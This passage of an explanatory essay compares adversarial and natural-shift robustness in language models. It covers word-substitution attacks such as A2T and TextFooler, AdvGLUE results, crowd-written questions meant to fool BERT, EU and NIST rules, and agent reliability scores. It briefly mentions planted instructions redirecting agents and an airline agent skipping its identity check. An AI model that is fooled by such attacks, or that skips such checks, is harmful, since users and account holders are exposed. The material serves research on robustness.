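3. Reject a substitute if it is a different part of speech, or if a small language model judges that the sentence's meaning has changed too much.
4. Keep the altered example, with its original label, once the model gets it wrong.

The model then trains on both the original and altered examples. The attack has to be fast because it runs again before every pass through the training data. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took A2T about 6,000 seconds, compared with about 17,000 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi also tested a variant, A2T-MLM, which takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, as BERT-ATTACK does. These words fit the sentence better but can reverse its meaning, since "bad" fits in most places where "good" does.

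### Gains under attack

Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB, SMART and InfoBERT on AdvGLUE. InfoBERT adds terms to the training loss that discourage the model from relying on uninformative details of the input.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Change on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | +3.50 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | +0.26 |
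| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | -4.17 |
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | -3.39 |

(The paper's text gives SMART's gain as 3.71 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.50.)

SMART's gain with RoBERTa comes from one task, RTE, which has only 304 items in AdvGLUE. Accuracy on RTE rose from 45.39% to 70.39%, while the average over the other four tasks fell from 51.4 to 49.5. FreeLB's overall gain was tiny, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. It lowered RoBERTa's scores on four of the five word-level attacks by about 4 to 8 points, but raised them by 29 points on the CheckList templates, 30 on AdvSQuAD and 12 on ANLI. FreeLB trains on altered word embeddings, so one would expect the opposite pattern.

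These methods therefore did not reliably improve AdvGLUE scores. The surrogate penalty also makes the scores harder to compare, because a method could raise RoBERTa's score by making its errors less like those of the RoBERTa surrogates, without making the model harder to attack.

A2T worked more consistently against attacks run separately on each model. Its own attack succeeded on 42.9% of film reviews against an ordinary BERT and 12.7% against one trained with A2T. Yoo and Qi then tested four attacks not used in training, on two models and four datasets. A2T lowered the success rate in 30 of these 32 comparisons and A2T-MLM in 29. Some of the reductions were very small. On short reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 91.6% to 90.6%.

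### Accuracy on new sources

Because A2T and A2T-MLM both made models harder to attack, their results on new sources are a fair test of whether natural-shift robustness follows. The table shows how many points each method added to the accuracy of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, calculated from the published averages of three runs:

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
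|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Yelp | +0.37 | -1.46 | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | -2.15 | -5.28 | +0.03 | -0.49 |
| Yelp → IMDB | +0.93 | -3.30 | -0.08 | -1.50 |
| SNLI → MNLI | +0.45 | -2.41 | +0.22 | -2.84 |
| Average | -0.10 | -3.11 | +0.12 | -1.11 |

A2T improved accuracy on the new source in six of eight cases, as Yoo and Qi emphasise, but each improvement was under one point. One large loss cancelled them out, leaving an average change of almost zero. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 2.1 points on average.

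Greater adversarial robustness therefore came with unchanged natural-shift accuracy under one method and lower accuracy under the other. Wrong labels in the A2T-MLM training examples probably explain the difference. If A2T-MLM changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and keeps the label "positive", the model learns a false association that lowers its accuracy on text from any source. Yoo and Qi suspect that such examples are common in A2T-MLM, and models trained with it also lost accuracy on the original test sets.

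In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) found that perturbing embeddings while fine-tuning BERT-base improved results on data from new sources. Their method was similar to FreeLB. They tried two limits on the perturbation, one on its overall size (ℓ2) and one on the change to any single number in the embedding (ℓ∞).

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary training | Noise limited overall | Noise limited per number |
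|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| MNLI telephone calls → letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| MNLI telephone calls → face-to-face talk | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |

All eight changes are positive and average about 1.5 points. Accuracy on held-out text from the training source changed by about half a point at most, so a general improvement doesn't explain the whole gain. Results were less consistent for judging how similar two sentences are. For instance, models trained on video captions did worse on image captions, while those trained on headlines did better on other news text.

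The table has no scores under attack for these BERT models, so it doesn't show whether the noise that helped them on new sources also made them harder to fool. FreeLB's results on AdvGLUE are a reason to doubt that it did. The noise could have helped through regularisation, by stopping the models from fitting their training examples too closely, which would help on new text whether or not it helped against an attacker.

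Yoo and Qi's experiments also tested the other direction. One of their baselines, SSMBA, was designed to improve accuracy on new sources. It creates extra training examples by blanking out words and having a language model fill them in. SSMBA lowered the success rates of the A2T and A2T-MLM attacks in 12 of 16 comparisons, and by around 30% for both models on IMDB when the attack was A2T. But it also lowered accuracy on new sources in six of eight cases, by 0.3 points on average.

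### Questions written to fool a model

Developers can also train on adversarial examples that people write. Existing adversarial and ordinary datasets usually have different passages, writers and instructions, so comparing them wouldn't show whether this training helps. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

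The researchers recruited 984 online workers, of whom 741 wrote questions and the rest checked them. They randomly assigned each writer to fool BERT-large, fool ELECTRA-large, or write ordinary questions without a model. Every group worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers produced five questions per passage and marked the answers in the text. All writers received the same base pay, but those facing a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The project collected over 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

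For the comparison with BERT, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. They used passages for which three of the five adversarial questions had fooled BERT. From each passage, the first set took those three questions, the second took three of the five at random, and the third took three ordinary questions about the same passage. They fine-tuned models on each set, alone or together with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions (real searches by Google users), and repeated each run ten times.

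The table gives average exact-match scores, the share of answers that match the correct one word for word. The adversarial average covers three sets that other researchers had collected by having people fool a model. The natural-shift average covers ten question-answering datasets on subjects such as biomedicine, news and school textbooks. It leaves out Natural Questions, since that is the training source, and DROP, which people also wrote against a model. (The averages are calculated from the published scores.)

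| Training data | BERT, adversarial | BERT, natural shift | RoBERTa, adversarial | RoBERTa, natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 8.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| plus ordinary new questions | 19.1 | 36.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| plus a random sample of adversarial questions | 23.8 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| plus questions that fooled BERT | 22.7 | 29.1 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

(The equivalent figures for ELECTRA repeat many of BERT's exactly, which looks like a copying error, so they are not included.)

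Both models scored higher on adversarial tests, but lower on questions from other sources, when trained on adversarial questions rather than the same number of ordinary ones. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT averaged 8 points higher on adversarial tests than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions, and almost 7 points lower on natural-shift tests. This is the best evidence that training on adversarial text can improve adversarial robustness while reducing natural-shift robustness, because the random assignment rules out differences in writers and passages as the cause.

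Compared with adding nothing, the adversarial questions raised BERT's natural-shift average by at least nine points, since BERT needed more data of any kind. RoBERTa was already much better on other sources, and its average fell by almost six points with the questions that had fooled BERT but by less than half a point with the random sample. Both sets gave RoBERTa the same adversarial gain, so keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT hurt it on other sources without helping it more on adversarial ones.

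The writers' choice of questions may explain this. In a test set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In an equally large set of questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers earned more by asking about something else. Training on their questions would give a model fewer examples of the types common in ordinary datasets and more of the unusual types. The unusual types may be why adversarial training helped on DROP, a test that often requires arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training only on the random adversarial sample and 24.4 after training only on ordinary questions.

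Nie and colleagues got a more favourable result with ANLI, which was collected over several rounds. They found that training on more rounds improved accuracy on adversarial examples, and that mixing ordinary and adversarial training data also improved accuracy on the original test sets. This doesn't contradict Kaushik and colleagues, because the original test sets measure in-distribution accuracy. But it shows that adversarial examples needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Repeated rounds might also produce a more balanced dataset than a single round against one fixed model.

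### Two theories with opposite predictions

Yi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why adversarial training should help with natural shift. Suppose P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is a new one, and one can pair the inputs so that each input from Q is within distance r of its partner from P. Every input in Q is then a small perturbation of one in P. If f(x) is the model's loss on x, and changes of size r raise the average loss by at most ε even when an attacker chooses them, then:

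$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}[f(x')] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} f(x+\delta)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] + \epsilon$$

The average loss on the new source can't exceed the worst-case loss near the old one. This is a simplified version for a model whose performance on all of P is known. For a model tested on only n training examples, the theorem requires robustness to changes of size 2r and adds another term:

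$$M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

M is the largest possible loss, d is how many numbers describe an input, D measures how far apart inputs can be, and θ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This term is very large for text. For a single BERT-base embedding, d is 768, and if the exponent is only 3, the term is about 193 times M with SST-2's 67,349 examples. The guarantee is then uninformative, because the loss can never exceed M anyway.

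The argument also requires r to be small, and Yi and colleagues say it doesn't apply to data far from the training distribution. It could cover typos or slight rephrasing. But a long IMDB review isn't a small perturbation of a one-sentence SST-2 review, so the theory doesn't explain the gains in their sentiment experiments.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. They study a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The features follow a normal distribution, and only some of them, the core features, affect the correct answer. For such a model, the loss under attack is exactly:

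$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + (c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q)^2$$

σ² is the ordinary squared error, θ is the list of weights, and ε is now the size of the attack. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 - c₁². With no attack, the formula reduces to σ². An attack adds a penalty for large weights, and q determines how to measure their size.

Suppose a model rates film reviews using two features, the amount of praise and the mention of a celebrated director, which always rise and fall together in the training reviews. The model can put a weight of 1 on praise or 0.5 on each feature and predict the ratings equally well. If the attack's overall (ℓ2) size is limited, the most it can change the predicted rating is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first option and about 0.71 for the second. Adversarial training therefore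 leads the model to use the director as well as praise, because an attacker has to divide the same effort between two features.

Whether spreading the weight across features helps depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker can change every feature by the same amount at once (an ℓ∞ attack), the sum of the weights determines how much the output can change, and that sum is 1 whether or not the weight is spread. Spreading it then helps only if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the core one, so that a smaller weight is enough.

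Both theories can be right because they concern different shifts. In the film example, suppose both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correct rating equals the amount of praise. On product reviews, the director feature becomes unrelated to praise but keeps its variance:

| Model | Largest change to its rating from an attack of size 0.2 | Squared error on product reviews |
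|---|---|---|
| Uses praise only | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uses praise and director equally | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The second model is better protected against any small change, as in Yi and colleagues' argument, but it does worse when a feature stops predicting the answer, as in Moayeri and colleagues' argument. The director feature barely changes under a shift that alters each review only slightly, but in product reviews it has no connection to the rating.

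Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features are completely separate in their model, which may not be true of real data. In text, the same word can be both. For example, "predictable" is a criticism of a thriller but could be praise for a car's brakes.

### The record for images

Moayeri and colleagues tested their prediction on 20 adversarially trained image models. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur or noise but keeps the usual backgrounds, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles, it fell more than proportionally. When they pasted land birds onto water backgrounds and water birds onto land backgrounds, all ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary models did.

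Yi and colleagues found a much larger benefit on ImageNet-C, where adversarial training raised one model's accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%. The studies differ on how much adversarial training helps with blur and noise, but ObjectNet is closer than ImageNet-C to the case of text from another source.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, carried over little or not at all to new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

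Adversarially trained models showed some effective robustness to small differences between neighbouring video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one set of videos. But the training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still scored 8.5 points below the models they came from. The gain in effective robustness fits the theory that adversarial training helps with nearby shifts.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. For a given architecture, adversarial training improved robustness to attacks but reduced accuracy on most of their shifted datasets. Pretraining on more data improved accuracy under natural shift.

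### Why text may differ

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy in image models, which accounts for part of their loss under natural shift, but it often doesn't in text models. A2T raised accuracy on the original test set in six of eight cases, and both SMART and FreeLB raised RoBERTa's GLUE average. A text model can therefore gain some adversarial robustness without starting from a lower score when the data source changes.

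Pretraining may also limit the damage. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on a wide range of text, then adversarially fine-tuned for only a few passes through a much smaller dataset. Moayeri and colleagues' models were trained on ImageNet alone. A language model that has already learned how people praise phones and books may lose little of that knowledge when it is trained to resist altered film reviews.

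Word substitution can also weaken some shortcuts and strengthen others. If A2T replaces "riveting" with "gripping", the model has to learn a wider vocabulary of praise, which could help on new sources. But "not" has few synonyms, so the attack will usually leave it unchanged. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction might then rely on it even more, because it is one of the few words that stay in place. Image noise leaves no comparable part of the input unchanged. A developer could check for this by testing a model before and after A2T on inference examples where "not" appears but the answer isn't "contradiction".

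## Whether both belong under one notion of reliability

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The definition doesn't specify whether those conditions include an opponent. A platform that filters false news has to assume that they do, while a shop that sorts customer reviews may not need to. The word "reliability" can therefore cover both adversarial and natural-shift robustness, but it is less clear that a single score can cover both.

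### The case for one notion

A model can fail on both an altered film review and an ordinary book review because neither looks much like its training data. Either way, the person relying on the model gets a wrong label. The model's input also doesn't include the writer's intentions, and "terrib1e" could be a typo or an attempt to get past a filter.

One flaw can also cause both kinds of failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's customer service agent that skips its identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

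A single score is also easier to use. A buyer choosing among five models has to rank them. If each model has two scores, the buyer must also decide how much each score matters, often with less expertise than the people who ran the tests.

The best argument against a single reliability score is that it can hide large changes. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT raised its adversarial score and lowered its natural-shift score by nearly as much, so the average of the two rose by less than a point. A developer who saw only that average would think the choice of training data hardly mattered.

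### The case for two

A natural-shift score estimates how often a model errs. If a model gets 90% of a random sample of a shop's product reviews right, the shop can expect about ten errors in every hundred similar reviews. An adversarial score gives a rough idea of how easily an opponent could find an input that fools the model. Most of AdvGLUE's examples had already fooled other models, so 40% accuracy on them doesn't predict 60 errors in every hundred texts that customers write.

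The difference matters because an opponent can reuse an input that causes an error. A model might misread a strange phrase that appears in one of every million ordinary posts. The resulting error rate would be negligible on those posts, but a spammer who discovers the phrase can put it in every message.

Someone who prefers one notion can answer that natural-shift scores aren't pure frequencies either, because testers choose which datasets to include, and the selection for BOSS favoured difficult ones. Both scores then depend on how well the selected data match what the model will face. A buyer who knows what share of inputs will be hostile can combine the two scores into one expected error rate.

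### A choice between two models

Suppose model A scores 90% on natural shift and 40% on adversarial inputs, and model B scores 84% and 60%. Their plain averages are 65 and 72, which favours B. Now let h be the share of hostile inputs in actual use, and assume for the moment that both scores carry over to it. The expected errors per hundred inputs are:

$$\text{A: } 10(1-h) + 60h = 10 + 50h \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 16(1-h) + 40h = 16 + 24h$$

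The two are equal when 26h = 6, so A makes fewer errors when less than about 23% of the inputs are hostile.

| Hostile share | A's errors per 100 | B's errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 18.4 |
| 23% | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 50% | 35.0 | 28.0 |

The last row corresponds to the plain averages. Choosing B based on those averages means assuming that half of all inputs are attacks, which would be absurd for the shop.

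Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a successful attack is c times as bad as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes 6/(6 + 20c). It drops to 5.7% when c is 5 and to 2.9% when c is 10.

A bigger problem is that h depends on which model the buyer picks. Suppose a platform receives 900 ordinary posts a day, and 100 hostile ones when it uses B. B makes 144 + 40 = 184 errors. A would make 90 + 60 = 150 on the same traffic, so it looks better. But 60% of hostile posts get past A, compared with 40% for B, which gives attackers a reason to send more of them. If the number of hostile posts doubles after the platform switches to A, A makes 90 + 120 = 210 errors. A loses its advantage once hostile posts reach 157 a day, or about 15% of traffic. So the platform could measure h perfectly under B, find that it is 10%, and wrongly choose A.

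Attackers can also respond by rewriting blocked posts, which favours A. Suppose each attacker rewrites a blocked post up to four times, and every version has an independent chance of success. About 99% of hostile posts would then eventually get past A and 92% past B. If each post counts once, however many versions its author tried, the break-even share rises to 47%, because accuracy on ordinary posts matters more when persistent attackers beat both models almost every time. The scores of 40 and 60 don't reflect either response because they come from a fixed set of examples.

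### How laws and standards divide the matter

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers ordinary faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and permits backup plans as one solution. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it lists adversarial examples alongside attacks on the training data. Under the Act, what researchers call adversarial robustness is therefore part of cybersecurity.

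Natural shift is harder to place. A review from a new website is neither an error nor a fault, although "inconsistencies" might stretch to cover it. Natural shift could also come under accuracy, since providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, points out that the Act doesn't clearly define any of the three terms.

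As a result, commentators use "robustness" in different ways. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses it for resistance to people who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards, and deals with other kinds elsewhere. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists paragraphs 4 and 5 as separate duties. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which proposes a method for showing that autonomous systems are safe, splits a single concern, "lack of robustness", into malicious attacks and natural variation such as sensor noise. Under this method, developers may argue that attacks aren't relevant to their system, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use has to approve the argument. Both kinds of robustness stay under one heading, but developers can't use a good result on one test to excuse a bad result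 on the other.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 15. A new provision elsewhere in the Act lets some high-risk systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision does not cover the article's accuracy and robustness requirements, so a security assessment cannot replace a test for ordinary errors.

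The amendment also delayed the duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Article 15 itself sets no minimum level for either kind of robustness.

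NIST makes a similar distinction in its voluntary framework, which is under revision. It treats robustness and generalizability as the same thing and places them under "valid and reliable", but puts adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". However, it defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which is broad enough to include attacks, and it acknowledges that resilience is related to robustness.

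NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a reason to compare lowest scores rather than averages. By that rule, B (60) ranks above A (40). But the lowest score depends on how difficult the testers made each suite. If the adversarial suite is hard enough, it will always produce the lowest score, and natural-shift robustness will never affect the choice.

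### What existing measures of reliability include

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has a robustness measure that falls between the two kinds. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes making several versions of an item, with changes such as different capitalisation or common misspellings, and scoring the model on the version it handles worst. This worst-case scoring resembles adversarial robustness, but the changes are mild ones that users make by accident, and HELM does not search for changes that fool a particular model. For two datasets, HELM also uses items that researchers edited so that the correct answer changes, to check whether the model notices.

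HELM leaves out both natural shift and adversarial robustness for practical reasons. Testing natural shift would have required knowing what each model was trained on, and testing adversarial robustness would have required too many queries tailored to each model.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a shorter version of the benchmark, later dropped the altered items too, on the grounds that the robustness scores were "well correlated with accuracy". Accuracy therefore stood in for robustness. Because the dropped items contained only simple changes, the correlation doesn't justify using accuracy in place of a test against attackers. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) again covers general capabilities, while safety has a separate leaderboard.

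Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader measure for AI agents, with four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with changed conditions
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows

Their robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 50% to 45%. The changes are simulated faults (such as timeouts), new data formats, and reworded instructions with typos and abbreviations. These are close to ordinary variation, though most alter existing tasks rather than add tasks from a new source.

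Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models scored near the maximum for handling faults and new formats but differed in how well they handled rewording. These results are compatible with HELM's finding that robustness follows accuracy. HELM's worst-case scores tend to be higher for more accurate models, and dividing by ordinary accuracy removes much of that effect.

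Rabanser and colleagues limit their reliability framework to natural variation and accidental faults, and they tested no attacks. In their plans for future research, they note that attacks affect all four parts of reliability in the framework. A planted instruction can change how an agent behaves, go unnoticed by the agent and lead to unlimited harm. If so, adversarial robustness is better understood as a second set of conditions for measuring every part of reliability than as one of the parts.

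They are also why the classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to agents. Engineers calculate a system's probability of failure from its operational profile, the mix of demands it will meet, but agents have no fixed profile. The hostile share h in the example above is one entry in such a profile, and attackers can change it at will.

Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score well on an average. The same reasoning applies to adversarial failures, which may be rare in ordinary use but very harmful when they happen. Deniz and colleagues' *aiXamine* reports separate scores for adversarial and restyled text, alongside an overall score.

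### When one test can replace the other

Substitution means using the result of one test to predict the result of the other, while averaging means running both and combining the results. How high the correlation r must be to justify substitution depends on the decision. The figures in the table apply if scores on the two tests follow a joint normal distribution and adversarial scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error in predicting an adversarial score is then 10√(1 − r²) points, and the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

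| Correlation (r) | Typical error in the predicted adversarial score | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.7 points | 67% |
| 0.75 | 6.6 points | 77% |
| 0.90 | 4.4 points | 86% |
| 0.95 | 3.1 points | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1.4 points | 95% |

The correlation of 0.75 reported in *aiXamine* might be high enough for dropping the worst models from a long list. It is too low for choosing between two finalists, because it would put about one random pair in four in the wrong order, and finalists are usually closer together than random pairs. About 0.95 seems a reasonable minimum for that.

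A buyer who needs a minimum score has to allow for prediction error. To be 95% confident that a model's adversarial accuracy is at least 60%, the buyer needs a predicted score of about 65% if the correlation is 0.95, and about 71% if it is 0.75.

The correlation must also hold for the models under consideration, and the estimate must be precise. An observed correlation of 0.95 across 19 models has a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.98. It would take about 33 models to raise the lower end to 0.90. Even then, developers could break the relationship by training for the one test that remains. A platform would still have to test against new attacks if the correlation with AdvGLUE were high, because AdvGLUE is only a substitute for those attacks.

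If two tests measure the same thing with independent errors, their average is more precise than either score, so a high correlation supports averaging as well as substitution. With a low correlation, an average can still be right if its weights match the model's use. If a known and stable share h of inputs is hostile, the model's expected accuracy is (1 − h) times its natural-shift score plus h times its adversarial score. Equal weights rarely match real use, and under them the test with the wider gaps between models determines the ranking. Models A and B are 6 points apart on natural shift and 20 points apart on adversarial inputs, so the adversarial test alone determines which has the higher unweighted average.

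When attackers can change h, a buyer can instead set a minimum adversarial score and choose the model with the best natural-shift score among those that reach it. Model A wins if the minimum is 35 but is ruled out if it is 50. The buyer still has to choose the minimum, which should depend on how much damage a successful attack could do and whether anyone checks the model's output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an organisation deploys an agent, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.
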